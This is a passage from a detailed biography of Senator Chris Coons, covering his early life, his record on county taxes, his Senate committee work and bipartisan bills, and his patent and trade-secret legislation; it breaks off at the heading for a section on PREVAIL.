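# Senator Chris Coons: his career from Delaware county government to technology law in the Senate

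## Education, early work and New Castle County government, 1963 to 2010

Christopher Andrew Coons (born September 9, 1963) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented Delaware in the United States Senate since November 2010. He is known for his work on foreign policy, for writing bills with Republican colleagues, and for his interest in patent and copyright law. That interest led to his NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give every person a federal right over digital replicas (realistic computer-generated copies) of their voice and likeness. He worked for nonprofit organizations and as a company lawyer, then spent a decade in the government of New Castle County, the most populous of Delaware's three counties, before joining the Senate.

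Senators do most of their detailed work in committees, each covering a field such as foreign relations or the courts, and most committees have subcommittees. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which hearings to hold and which bills to put to a vote. The ranking member, the minority party's senior member on the committee or subcommittee, leads that party's side and bargains with the chair but cannot schedule hearings or votes. When the Senate majority changes, the new majority party takes over the chairs. These posts matter because a bill ordinarily goes to a committee first, and many bills never leave it. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons, he sits on five committees: Appropriations (which divides up federal spending), Foreign Relations, Judiciary, Small Business and Entrepreneurship, and Ethics. He is the ranking Democrat on the Appropriations subcommittee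 for defense and vice chair of Ethics, where the parties hold equal numbers of seats.

### Amherst, Nairobi and Yale

Coons grew up in Hockessin, outside Wilmington, and went to Tower Hill, a private school in the city. His early politics were Republican. He campaigned for Ronald Reagan at 17, and after his first year at Amherst College in Massachusetts he spent a summer working for William Roth, Delaware's Republican senator. In 1983 he helped found the Amherst College Republicans and won a Truman Scholarship, a federal award for students who plan careers in public service. According to the Truman Center's *Chris Coons*, he was the first Truman Scholar to serve in the Senate. But by November 1984 he was speaking for the Amherst Democrats in a pre-election debate against former roommates who led the Republican club.

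Coons spent the spring semester of his junior year at the University of Nairobi. His account of how his views changed, Coons (1985), ran in the student newspaper on May 23, 1985, under the title "Chris Coons: The Making of a Bearded Marxist". The title came from his friends' joke that Africa was a catalytic converter that took in clean-shaven, clear-thinking Americans and sent back bearded Marxists. But Coons thought he had been "ready to change" before he left. Courses on cultural anthropology and the Vietnam War in his second year had already made him doubt that Americans enjoyed equal opportunity, or that their country was the beacon of freedom he had believed it to be.

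In Kenya, Coons lived for a month with a struggling family and studied under a Marxist professor whom he admired. He also befriended a wealthy businessman who believed the poor were poor because they were lazy, an argument Coons knew from home. Coons thought it was false of many black Kenyans and a convenient story for people who had prospered by working for the British colonists. He began to suspect that his own faith in free enterprise "might be largely untrue". He had gone to Nairobi wondering, among other things, whether Marxism was an evil ideology. In the piece he left that question open and did not endorse Marxism. By the end he had "returned to loving America", while still aware of its failures. He told students much the same story in 2012, describing his earlier self as "a young Reaganite Republican graduate of Tower Hill" (Casini, 2012, *U.S. Sen. Chris Coons*).

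He graduated in 1985 with a bachelor's degree in chemistry and political science and went to Washington to work for the Investor Responsibility Research Center. Colleges were then under pressure to sell their shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. Coons surveyed 175 colleges for a six-page paper, *Dealing with Divestment* (1986), on the policies a college could adopt. One was to refuse to hold shares in companies that would not give shareholders information about their business.

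Coons soon tired of research. In *Why I went to seminary* (2015) he recalled traveling to Kenya and South Africa with a religious group, the Plowshares Institute, and staying on for four months. He volunteered with the South African Council of Churches, where he worked with Archbishop Desmond Tutu, and helped a Kenyan woman who was starting an orphanage outside Nairobi. Back in the United States he joined the Coalition for the Homeless in New York and traveled between shelters across the country. The advocates he most admired there had professional training, and he concluded that his own work would be limited without it.

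Coons entered Yale Law School in 1988. He joined students in its housing clinic who sued the governor of Connecticut on behalf of homeless people, and won. Coons put the number of plaintiffs at 1,200 families, but Delaware Liberal's *Adventures Of Our Senate Candidates* (2010), a blog post summarizing a profile in the Wilmington *News Journal*, put it at 1,200 men, women and children. In his second semester he sat in on a divinity course about Augustine, Aquinas, Luther and Calvin, took more such courses, and then enrolled at Yale Divinity School as well. Some of his law school friends stopped speaking to him because of it. He received his law degree and a master's in ethics in 1992. He had thought about becoming a Presbyterian minister, but the prospect of ordination exams in Hebrew and Greek helped put him off, according to Ferguson's *Chris Coons of Delaware talks about his faith formation*.

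### Nonprofit work and W. L. Gore & Associates

As a law student, Coons founded a Delaware chapter of the "I Have a Dream" Foundation, which supports children from low-income families from elementary school to college. After Yale, he clerked for Judge Jane Richards Roth of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. He then joined the foundation's national office. According to his Senate office, he set up and ran a program there in fifteen cities under AmeriCorps, the federal national service program, whose members recruited and trained mentors for the students.

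In 1996 Coons came home to work as in-house counsel at W. L. Gore & Associates, the privately held Delaware manufacturer of Gore-Tex fabric and other advanced materials. His mother had married the company's president, Robert W. Gore, in 1977. Coons stayed for eight years, the last of them overlapping with his first elected office. His listed duties were the ethics training program, relations with the federal government, legal work on electronic commerce, and general commercial contracts, none of which is patent work. *Meet Chris*, published by his Senate office, nevertheless presents the job as a grounding in his later specialty, saying it showed him "firsthand" how much intellectual property protection matters to investment in new technology. That may well be so, since a lawyer at a company that depends on its inventions could hardly avoid learning something about patents.

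### New Castle County

New Castle County had about 535,000 residents in 2009, roughly 60 percent of the state's population. Its government runs police, paramedics, parks, libraries and sewers. The elected county executive runs the departments and proposes the budget, and the county council votes on the budget and the tax rate. Coons won the council presidency in 2000 and served from 2001 to 2005. According to Delaware Liberal, he led a two-year fight as president for the county's first program to register and inspect rental housing, and as executive he set up a task force on rental properties with high crime and building-code violations. His staff also credit him with preserving open space and with the Safe Streets partnership, which removed dangerous parole violators from neighborhoods. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Chris Coons Biography* puts the preserved open space at "hundreds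 of acres", while another version puts it at "thousands".

Money was the main issue during Coons's years as county executive, from January 2005 to November 2010. He had campaigned in 2004 on a promise not to raise taxes, but in May 2006 he won council approval for the first of three property tax increases. *Christine O'Donnell ad accuses Chris Coons of proposing property tax hikes*, a PolitiFact fact-check by Farley (2010), is the fullest account.

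| Year | Tax increase | Average annual bill | Council vote on tax rate | Spending in the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5% | up $16 to $342 | 9–4 | Up 7%, to $230 million |
| 2007 | 17.5% | up $60 to $402 | 8–5 | $14 million in cuts; 61 vacant jobs eliminated |
| 2009 | 25% | up $100 to about $501 | 8–5 | $29 million in cuts; 97 unfilled jobs eliminated; 5% pay cut for most staff |

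Together, the increases raised the rate by 54 percent (1.05 × 1.175 × 1.25 ≈ 1.54), more than their sum of 47.5 percent, because they compounded.

The county relied heavily on its share of the real estate transfer tax, a charge on property sales, and receipts fell with the housing market. In *County Executive Coons' FY2010 Budget Address*, delivered in March 2009, Coons told the council that it had planned on $31 million from the tax that year and could now expect about $16 million. He put the coming year's deficit at more than $40 million, or $48 million with pension losses included, and the five-year shortfall at $200 million. He and the council had just held twelve public meetings to ask residents which services they valued and what they would pay for them.

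Coons split the budget gap between roughly $23 million in cuts and savings and $21 million in new property tax. He canceled or delayed about $75 million of building projects, reduced grants to charities and the volunteer fire service, and ended popular public events. Senior staff had already taken a 7 percent pay cut. He asked the unions for something similar and warned that he would otherwise eliminate 75 to 100 filled jobs, including police and paramedics. He refused to close the gap by draining the county's reserves, arguing that the county would then face the same problem the following year with no reserves left.

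The unions settled, and after the council passed the budget, Coons told residents in *Message from County Executive Chris Coons* (2009) that more than 900 employees had accepted a 5 percent reduction and that the $23 million cut was the largest in the county's history. The *News Journal*, whose reporting Farley used, gave a larger figure of $29 million but ranked the cut second. Farley recorded only nine layoffs, all of paramedics in training.

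The dispute over union pay returned in 2010. Police and paramedics had agreed to three years of lower pay, but three other union locals, with 725 members between them, had agreed to only one year. Coons told those locals that layoffs were "their choice" if they refused to extend the lower pay, according to WHYY's *Layoffs loom for New Castle County workers*. He was running for the Senate by then, and he said voters would still expect him to make hard choices. Two months of talks ended in a deal worth $2.1 million, with no layoffs. New Castle County (2010) announced a final budget of $235.5 million, with no property tax increase but a 4 percent rise in sewer rates.

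A Wilmington lawyer writing in Delaware Libertarian's *New Castle County Executive Chris Coons* (2009) dismissed the personnel savings as "paltry", wanted much deeper cuts, and complained that city residents paid both city and county property tax while receiving mainly city services. A supporter made a more awkward criticism in the comments under Delaware Liberal's *Castle Previews His November Strategy* (2010). She thought the county needed the money, but pointed out that two of the three increases had come before the national crash, and that Coons had presided over the council for four years before making his pledge. She argued that he had either known the state of the county's finances and promised anyway, or not been paying attention. Another reader replied that the council had no auditors and depended on the previous executive's figures. A third quoted the state law under which the council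 itself appoints the county auditor, which makes that defense look weak, at least as an excuse for the promise.

The tax increases themselves are easier to defend. In September 2010 the rating agency Fitch gave the county's bonds its top grade, AAA, in a release that Delaware Business Blog reprinted as *Fitch Rates New Castle County, DE GOs 'AAA'; Outlook Stable*. Fitch attributed the county's persistent deficits to spending growth as well as falling transfer tax revenue, so the recession was not the only cause. Reserves had dropped by more than 30 percent between fiscal 2004 and 2009. Fitch credited the 25 percent tax increase and cost controls with largely closing the budget gap. It expected a small surplus for fiscal 2010, but noted that the county still forecast smaller deficits in later years.

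The same release helps settle an argument from the 2010 campaign. In a televised debate, excerpted in OnTheIssues' *Chris Coons on Budget & Economy*, Coons cited the AAA rating as proof of good management, and his Republican opponent, Christine O'Donnell, replied that he had inherited it. He answered that the agencies rate a county again each time it borrows. Both were right, because the county had built up its large reserves between the late 1990s and fiscal 2003, before he became executive, and he kept the rating through a housing collapse, in good part by raising taxes. His Senate staff's later statement that he "balanced six budgets by eliminating wasteful spending" omits the tax increases.

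### The 2010 special election

Joe Biden won another Senate term in 2008, the same day he won the vice presidency, and resigned the seat in January 2009. His former chief of staff, Ted Kaufman, was appointed to the seat but did not want to keep it. Delaware scheduled a special election in November 2010 for the remaining four years. Democrats had expected Biden's son Beau, the state attorney general, to run. When he declined in January 2010, Coons entered the race, according to WHYY's *Coons now U.S. Senator*.

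Few people expected Coons to win. Mike Castle, the Republican favorite, was a former governor who had won nine terms in Delaware's only House seat and was known as a moderate. The Center for Politics' *Crystal Ball Outlook* (2009) had reported that Castle led even Beau Biden in early polls. Coons was less well known, and his tax record was easy to use in an attack advertisement. He chose to admit to it, telling Politico in June, "Guilty as charged, your honor," and asking whether he should have laid off police officers and closed libraries to save homeowners a hundred dollars a year.

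The national Republican campaign committee for the Senate prepared its case against Coons with Castle in mind as his opponent. A statement reprinted by Cirucci (2010), in *Coons Led County To Near Bankruptcy*, described Coons as trailing by double digits and accused him of driving the county to "the brink of bankruptcy". The accusation rested partly on his own warning that the county had been 18 months from running out of money, and partly on Fitch's decision in 2008 to lower the county's outlook from stable to negative. The criticism about the outlook was fair, though Fitch had restored it to stable by September 2010. The accounts do not support the bankruptcy charge, since at the end of fiscal 2009 the county still held reserves worth slightly more than half of a year's general fund spending. The committee also complained that spending had "skyrocketed" by 10 percent. On Farley's figures,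 the operating budget did grow by about that much between 2006 and 2011, or roughly 2 percent a year.

On September 14, Castle lost the Republican primary to O'Donnell, a marketing consultant backed by the Tea Party, the conservative movement against taxes and federal spending. She had lost to Biden in 2008, and her party's leaders had opposed her. The first polls after the primary showed Coons with a double-digit lead. In early October, a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll had him ahead by 53 percent to 36. In that poll, 85 percent of Democrats supported him, but only 68 percent of Republicans supported her. O'Donnell also had to explain an old television clip in which she said she had "dabbled" in witchcraft. She responded with a widely mocked advertisement that began with her denying she was a witch.

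She took up the tax attack in an advertisement styled like a horror film, which cast Coons as "The Taxman". Farley rated its claim about property taxes Mostly True rather than True because a majority of the council had voted for every increase. PolitiFact rated another claim, that Coons wanted to tax 911 calls, Barely True. He had proposed a charge on cell phone bills to pay for the emergency service, to match one already on landlines.

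Conservative writers had found the student article. In *Chris Coons*, written for The American Spectator, Lord quoted its most skeptical sentences about America, but not the passage about returning to love the country, and concluded that the candidate would serve a "radical redistributionist agenda". Another contributor guessed in the magazine's *The Other Delaware Candidate* that Coons was still a Marxist and cited the tax increases as evidence. O'Donnell said in the October 13 debate that Coons had "Marxist beliefs". Coons's campaign said the article's title was a joke among friends. Doug Mataconis, a blogger who thought there were better grounds for criticizing Coons, published the whole text in Outside the Beltway's *Chris Coons And "Bearded Marxism"* and judged it, probably rightly, the work of "a typical, liberal college student".

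The attacks did not reduce Coons's lead. In a second Fairleigh Dickinson poll, days before the vote, he led 57 percent to 36 overall and 72 to 20 among self-described moderates, the voters Castle would have competed for. On November 2 he won with 174,012 votes to O'Donnell's 123,053, or 56.6 percent to 40. Two years later he told the students in Delaware that Republicans in Washington were "terrified of becoming the next Mike Castle". Because the election filled a vacancy, Coons did not have to wait for the new Congress in January. He left the county executive's office and took his Senate seat on November 15, 2010.

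## Senate posts and work with Republicans

Vice President Biden swore Coons in to the seat Biden had held for 36 years. The following month Coons voted for New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and most bills need 60 of its 100 members to end debate, so a senator usually needs partners in the other party to pass anything. Coons has specialized in finding Republican partners, mostly through his committees.

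### What his committees control

The Foreign Relations Committee reviews treaties before the full Senate votes on them and holds a hearing for every nominee for ambassador. It also oversees the State Department, the foreign aid agencies, and American dealings with the United Nations and the World Bank, according to The Lugar Center's *Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*. Coons chaired its Africa subcommittee from 2011 through 2014, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*. The U.S. Senate's *Committee Assignments of the 119th Congress* now lists him as ranking member of the subcommittee for East Asia, the Pacific and international cybersecurity. He still sits on the Africa subcommittee, which Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs.

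Foreign Relations can authorize a program, but the Appropriations Committee decides how much money it gets. Coons joined Appropriations in June 2013, after Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey died and left a seat open. He gave up his place on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee to take it, and became the first Delaware senator on Appropriations in 40 years. The committee has twelve subcommittees, each responsible for part of the budget, and Coons sits on six.

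The largest of those budgets is the Pentagon's. Coons is the ranking member of the defense subcommittee, where nine Republicans and eight Democrats serve under the chair, former Republican leader Mitch McConnell, according to the Congressional Record's *Subcommittee Memberships of the Senate Committee on Appropriations for the 119th Congress* (2025). The chair needs Democratic votes to pass a spending bill, which gives Coons some leverage.

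In 2026 the administration tried to avoid part of that bargaining by seeking $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defense request for fiscal 2027 through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. In November Coons told reporters at a security conference in Halifax that Congress had run out of time for that, and that the final bill would be "closer to a trillion". His forecast seems to have been safe, since Senate appropriators had just released a $1.1 trillion bill and House appropriators had proposed $1 trillion, according to the Breaking Defense report on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons*. Coons wanted the parties to agree on a total before the end of the year, although waiting for the new Congress would have given Democrats more bargaining power.

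The Senate Judiciary Committee examines the president's nominees for federal judgeships and drafts legislation on immigration, bankruptcy, civil liberties, patents, copyrights and trademarks. Coons has served on several of its subcommittees and previously led two of them, the Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (the IP subcommittee) and the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (the Privacy subcommittee).

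The Ethics Committee has little influence over legislation. Its members investigate alleged misconduct by senators and their staff, give advice on the rules, and oversee financial disclosures, according to LegisLetter's *Christopher Coons*. The parties hold equal numbers of seats, so the chair's side can't outvote the other. Coons became vice chair in 2017, chair in February 2021 and vice chair again in January 2025. He and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, swapped positions each time the majority changed.

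### Biden and the State Department

Coons interned in Biden's Senate office, and the two have known each other for about four decades. During Biden's 2020 presidential campaign, Coons acted as a go-between with current and former Republican lawmakers, and the New York Times judged him "effective" in the role. That November, news reports named him as a candidate for secretary of state.

Biden chose Antony Blinken, a longtime adviser, as secretary of state and told Coons, "I need you in the Senate." He may have said this partly to be kind to a friend, but he did need Coons there. Control of the Senate still depended on two runoff elections in Georgia, and Republicans liked few of Biden's other allies in the chamber as much as they liked Coons.

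In early 2021 Coons became chair of the Appropriations subcommittee for foreign operations and the State Department, which he might have led as secretary of state. The post gave him oversight of funding for the Peace Corps, the International Monetary Fund and United Nations activities, according to Delaware Public Media's *Sen. Coons addresses global aid priorities as new chair of subcommittee* (2021). That June he flew to Taiwan on a military transport with Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, and Dan Sullivan, a Republican, to announce Biden's gift of 750,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses.

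Coons co-chaired Biden's 2024 re-election campaign, which Biden abandoned that July. Many Democrats have since kept their distance from Biden, but Jewish Insider's *Chris Coons warns White House over striking Iran* (2026) described Coons as his "most ardent defender" in politics. Coons also still argues for the foreign policy they shared, built on close alliances, while the party debates whether to keep it. After the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he warned that core American allies would not support a strike on Iran, and urged Trump to consult Congress and explain the case to the public before any attack.

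### Bills and trips with Republicans

Coons's office says a mentor taught him when he arrived in the Senate that two people do not have to agree on everything to work together, "just one thing". He has put this into practice through narrow bills, each with a Republican partner who cares about the same subject.

The best-known early example of Coons's work with Republicans was a bill to protect Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. In April 2018, FBI agents searched the office and hotel room of Michael Cohen, Trump's personal lawyer, and senators feared that Trump would respond by firing Mueller. Coons and fellow Democrat Cory Booker joined Republicans Lindsey Graham and Thom Tillis in introducing the Special Counsel Independence and Integrity Act. Under the bill, only a senior Justice Department official could dismiss a special counsel,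 and the official would have to give reasons in writing. A dismissed special counsel could obtain a fast court review within ten days and would get the job back if the judges found the dismissal improper.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 14 to 7, with several Republicans voting to restrain a president of their own party. But McConnell, then majority leader, would not bring it to the floor, and it never became law. Mueller finished his investigation anyway. The bill may have helped by convincing the White House that firing him would be politically damaging, though nobody can show that it did.

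Coons has also found Republican support on energy, again with limited results. In June 2023 he introduced the PROVE IT Act with Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican. It would have the Department of Energy measure the greenhouse gas emissions from making certain goods in the United States and abroad. The figures might help climate policy and might also favor American factories over dirtier foreign ones, so the two senators could support the bill for different reasons.

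Three years later he and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored the Energy Security Pacts Act. The bill would create a State Department office to strengthen supplies of energy and minerals abroad and weaken China's hold on those markets. The Foreign Relations Committee scheduled a vote on an amended version in June 2026 (Northey, 2026, *Senate panel sets vote on bill to create State Department energy office*).

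Coons also works with Republicans outside legislation. In January 2026, when Trump was pressing to take over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, Coons led a bipartisan delegation to Copenhagen, where it met Danish and Greenlandic legislators at the Danish Parliament. Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, said there that Congress had "tools at our disposal" to block a seizure, the Washington Examiner reported. The visit could not bind Trump, but it could show the Danes, who already knew that Democrats opposed him on Greenland, that a Republican senator would say so publicly too.

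His willingness to cooperate has limits. The day after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, he called for Trump's removal under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment and said that Cruz and Josh Hawley, who had challenged the election results, should resign. In November 2025, when Republican senators learned that the FBI had obtained their phone records, Coons called it potentially "a significant invasion" of their right to do their jobs. But he co-sponsored a bill to repeal a new provision that let senators sue for $500,000 over it.

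Coons's office says that he regularly rates among the most bipartisan senators. The best-known rating of this kind is the Bipartisan Index, which the Lugar Center, a policy institute, publishes with Georgetown University. It measures how often a member's bills attract co-sponsors from the other party and how often the member co-sponsors the other party's bills. The index includes bills that don't pass.

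By 2020 Coons had a lifetime score of 3 percent from the American Conservative Union, which picks a set of votes each year and calculates how often each member took the conservative side. On abortion, Planned Parenthood's political arm has given him 100 percent, and the National Right to Life Committee has given him zero.

These ratings are compatible because a senator can write many bills with Republicans and still vote with Democrats on almost everything that divides the parties, which is roughly what Coons does. Writing bills with Republicans works best on subjects where the parties have not yet taken fixed sides, and is much less useful on abortion or taxes.

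### Criticism from Democrats

Coons's most criticized vote came in March 2014, when he helped defeat Debo Adegbile, a civil rights lawyer whom President Barack Obama, a fellow Democrat, had nominated to run the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. Police organizations objected because Adegbile had worked on an appeal for Mumia Abu-Jamal, who had been convicted of murdering a Philadelphia police officer. Coons said that Adegbile would have been "an asset to the Justice Department", but that he was troubled that the nominee would face such strong opposition from law enforcement from the first day. He called the vote one of the hardest he had cast.

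Obama called the result "a travesty". In an open letter to Coons, students, faculty and alumni of his old law and divinity schools at Yale argued that his vote showed a lack of respect for the principle that everyone has a right to a vigorous legal defense. Coons's explanation did not really answer them. He conceded that Adegbile was qualified but opposed him because of other people's hostility, and that reasoning would let any group with enough influence veto a nominee. The division also investigates police departments, so whoever runs it can expect some hostility from them.

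In 2020 Jessica Scarane, a technology executive backed by the progressive group Brand New Congress, challenged Coons from the left in the Democratic primary. He beat her easily and did not move to the left afterward. In March 2021 he voted against Bernie Sanders's amendment to add a $15 minimum wage to Biden's pandemic relief bill.

In May 2024, news came that a Delaware seat on the Third Circuit, the appeals court where Coons had once clerked, would become vacant. Biden, Coons and Tom Carper, Delaware's other senator, chose not to nominate anyone, although Biden had more than eight months left in office. The Senate also failed to confirm Adeel Mangi, Biden's nominee for another vacancy on the same court.

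Trump filled both seats in 2025 and gave the court a conservative majority. For the Delaware seat he picked Jennifer Mascott, who had no license to practice law in the state. A Delaware nominee under Biden might have lost, as Mangi did, but Biden and the two senators gave up the chance without a vote, and federal judges serve for life. That is hard to excuse in Coons's case, because he was a member of the Judiciary Committee and a close friend of Biden.

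Israel has become another source of disagreement. In January 2024 Coons opposed a Sanders resolution that would have applied human rights conditions to military aid for Israel, and only 11 senators supported it. Two months later he urged Biden to recognize a "nonmilitarized" Palestinian state once the Gaza war ended.

In April 2026 the Senate voted on two measures to stop Israel from buying American bulldozers and 1,000-pound bombs. Coons was one of only seven Democrats who helped the Republicans, all of whom were opposed, to defeat both. In *Senator Coons Statement on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), he pointed out that he had voted the same day to end Trump's "war of choice" with Iran. He argued that because the war was continuing, he would not abandon an ally under attack. He added that his votes were not an endorsement of Benjamin Netanyahu's government.

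### Elections and the new majority

None of this has put his seat at risk. In 2014 he won his first full term with 55.8 percent of the vote, beating Kevin Wade, a Republican engineer and businessman, by 130,655 votes to 98,823. His lead of nearly 14 points was a little smaller than the one he had over O'Donnell four years earlier, in a bad year for Democrats nationally. In 2020 he defeated Lauren Witzke, a conservative activist who wanted to halt immigration for ten years, by 59 percent to 38.

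On November 3, 2026, Coons defeated the Republican Michael Katz, according to WBOC's *Chris Coons wins Delaware U.S. Senate general election* (2026). Byrne (2026) called the victory easy in *Sen. Coons wins easy reelection, securing another 6 years in U.S. Senate*. *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers* (Baker, 2026) reports that Democrats have won every statewide office on the Delaware ballot in each election cycle since 2016, so Coons's win should not be credited entirely to his reputation for moderation.

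The national result matters more for his next term, because Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans and will hold the majority when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. They have already elected Chuck Schumer majority leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the candidate of the party's left, as CBS News reported in *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

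The top Democratic position on Foreign Relations will also be vacant soon. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the ranking member, announced in March 2025 that she would not run again, according to Roll Call's *Democratic Sen. Jeanne Shaheen announces retirement in New Hampshire* (2025). Coons is next in line, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026) describes him as "set to chair" the committee.

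That is very likely but not yet official. Each party's senators choose their committee leaders and usually promote the next most senior member, according to Electoral-Vote.com's *Top Democrat on Two Major Senate Committees Will Change in January* (2026). The law firm K&L Gates' client guide, *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), notes that such decisions are informal until the new Congress convenes.

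Coons's other posts are less certain. He could also chair the defense appropriations subcommittee and the Ethics Committee, but his colleagues may not want one senator to lead so many panels, and the forecasts name him only for Foreign Relations. Electoral-Vote.com expects Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island to succeed the retiring Dick Durbin as the top Democrat on Judiciary.

As chair of Foreign Relations, Coons could refuse hearings to nominees he considered unfit, which would give him real power over Trump's choices for ambassadors and senior diplomats. He could also open investigations. On November 9 he wrote that anyone who had helped cut off Ukraine's ability to defend itself "must answer for it", and that Congress had to find out what had happened. The committee has little recent experience with investigations. The Lugar Center classed only one of the 127 hearings it held in 2021 and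 2022, under a Democratic chair and president, as investigative oversight.

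## Intellectual property work and the first AI hearings, 2014 to 2023

Coons's partnerships with Republicans have produced more in intellectual property, which covers rights to inventions, creative works, brands and business secrets. In 2014 he and Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to let companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets, and it passed in 2016 almost without opposition. His patent bills have been much harder to pass, but they first led him to work on AI.

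### The Defend Trade Secrets Act

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, such as a formula, a customer list or a manufacturing process. It needs no registration and can last forever, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The owner has no claim against a rival who works out the same thing independently.

Before 2016, a company whose secret was stolen could sue in state court or hope that federal prosecutors would bring charges. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gave it the right to sue in federal court, as owners of patents, copyrights and trademarks already could. A judge can order the thief to stop using the secret and to pay damages. In exceptional cases, the judge can also have property seized before hearing from the accused, to keep the secret from spreading. This can stop someone who is about to leave the country with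 stolen files, but the law restricts it because a company could also try to use it to disrupt a competitor.

The Senate passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act 87 to 0 and the House passed it 410 to 2, according to Covington's *President Obama Signs Defend Trade Secrets Act Into Law* (2016). Obama signed it on May 11, 2016, with Coons in the Oval Office. The bill's supporters included Boeing, Microsoft, Pfizer and DuPont. In his office's announcement, *President Obama signs Sen. Coons’ bill into law in Oval Office ceremony* (2016), Coons said he had acted after seeing thefts from American companies, including DuPont and Adesis, a small Delaware chemistry firm.

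He also gave a personal reason, which was that his former employer had "relied heavily on its trade secrets". He did not name the company, but it was plainly W. L. Gore. His time there helps explain his support for this law. It explains his patent bills less well, since he has usually defended those by citing foreign competition and small inventors.

His office promised that companies could now write one set of confidentiality policies under a uniform federal standard. That was somewhat optimistic because, as Pace Law Library points out, the act left state trade secret laws in place. A company may still have to deal with both federal and state law.

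### From patents to AI

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. Coons introduced the STRONG Patents Act in 2015 to make patents easier to defend. He introduced a revised version, the STRONGER Patents Act, in 2017 with Tom Cotton, a conservative Arkansas Republican, and again in 2019, but none of the three bills passed.

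In early 2019 Coons and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, persuaded the Judiciary Committee to revive its IP subcommittee, with Tillis as chair and Coons as ranking member. They began with patent eligibility, the question of what kinds of things can be patented. That April they and three House members published an outline for a new law, and Coons said that patent law "discourages innovation in some of the most critical areas of technology", naming AI first, then medical diagnostics and personalized medicine (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Sens. Coons and Tillis and Reps. Collins, Johnson, and Stivers Release Section* (2019)). At this point he saw AI as one more industry that needed patents and was not yet asking what AI systems might do to inventors or artists.

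### The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act

The outline responded to four Supreme Court decisions between 2010 and 2014, which limited patents on business methods, laws of nature, human genes and abstract ideas run on ordinary computers. Courts now apply a two-step test. A judge first asks whether a patent is directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. If it is, the judge strikes the patent down unless it adds something inventive. Much software consists of mathematics, and a diagnostic test usually depends on a natural relationship between a substance in the body and a disease, so patents on both are at risk.

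The subcommittee heard 45 witnesses on patent eligibility in 2019, and they disagreed so deeply that the effort stalled. Tillis introduced a bill without Coons in the next Congress. Coons joined him in 2023 on a new version, the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA), and they reintroduced it on May 1, 2025.

PERA would abolish the exceptions that judges have created and replace them with a list written by Congress. The list excludes:

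- mathematical formulas that are not part of a patentable invention;
- processes that are substantially economic, financial, business, social, cultural or artistic;
- processes performed only in the human mind or occurring in nature without human activity;
- unmodified human genes as they exist in the body;
- unmodified natural materials as they exist in nature.

An invention would still have to be new, not obvious and properly described. A business process could also qualify if it could not practically be done without a machine. A patent on an AI system that used mathematics to control a machine or analyze a medical scan would therefore have a better chance of surviving in court.

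The full Judiciary Committee held its first hearing on PERA on July 14, 2026. A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026) describes the testimony in detail. Andrei Iancu, who ran the patent office in Trump's first term, said one court had called a digital camera with several lenses an abstract idea, and another had called a diagnostic test for a muscle disease a law of nature. He said investment in diagnostics had fallen by more than $9 billion after one of the Supreme Court decisions. Sue Peschin of the Alliance for Aging Research said a commercial partner had abandoned a university's imaging test for Alzheimer's disease after the patent office rejected related applications.

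J. John Lee of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, replied that the present law is more predictable than its critics admit. Between 2012 and 2023, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld 85.3 percent of district court rulings on eligibility and 95.5 percent of the patent office's eligibility rulings. Lee also said the limits protect businesses from patent trolls, companies that make their money by suing over patents they do not use.

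Those percentages are weaker evidence against PERA than they seem. They show that judges usually agree on how to apply the test, which would also be true if the test reliably excluded useful inventions. Lee's argument about AI was stronger. After the hearing, Coons asked him in writing where the bill fell short and whether Congress needed to act at all. Lee answered in *Responses to Questions for the Record from Senator Coons* (Lee, 2026) that the patent office had granted nearly 50,000 AI patents in 2023 and that American businesses had received 75 percent of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025. Some of those patents might not survive a lawsuit, and investors choose American companies for many reasons besides patents. Still, those figures make it hard to conclude that eligibility law has held back American AI much, though its effect on diagnostics may be different.

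The main objection to PERA from medicine concerns genes. Debra Leonard, a retired pathology professor, recalled paying license fees for genetic tests before the Supreme Court limited gene patents in 2013. A single company once sold tests for the BRCA genes, which are linked to breast cancer, for about $4,000. There are now 284 such tests. PERA's supporters say it would keep human genes unpatentable, even when a laboratory has isolated them. Leonard argued that every genetic test purifies and enriches DNA, so a court might treat the gene as "modified" and allow the patent. Coons and Tillis encouraged the witnesses to keep talking, and Leonard was invited to suggest better wording. That seems the right response, since both sides say they want the same result on genes.

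Chuck Grassley, the committee's Republican chairman, said members were still "studying and trying to understand" the bill. Some senators worried that it would raise healthcare costs, according to Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs*. The bill's prospects in the next Congress are uncertain partly because Tillis, its lead sponsor, did not run for re-election in 2026.

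### PREVAIL and challenges to patents

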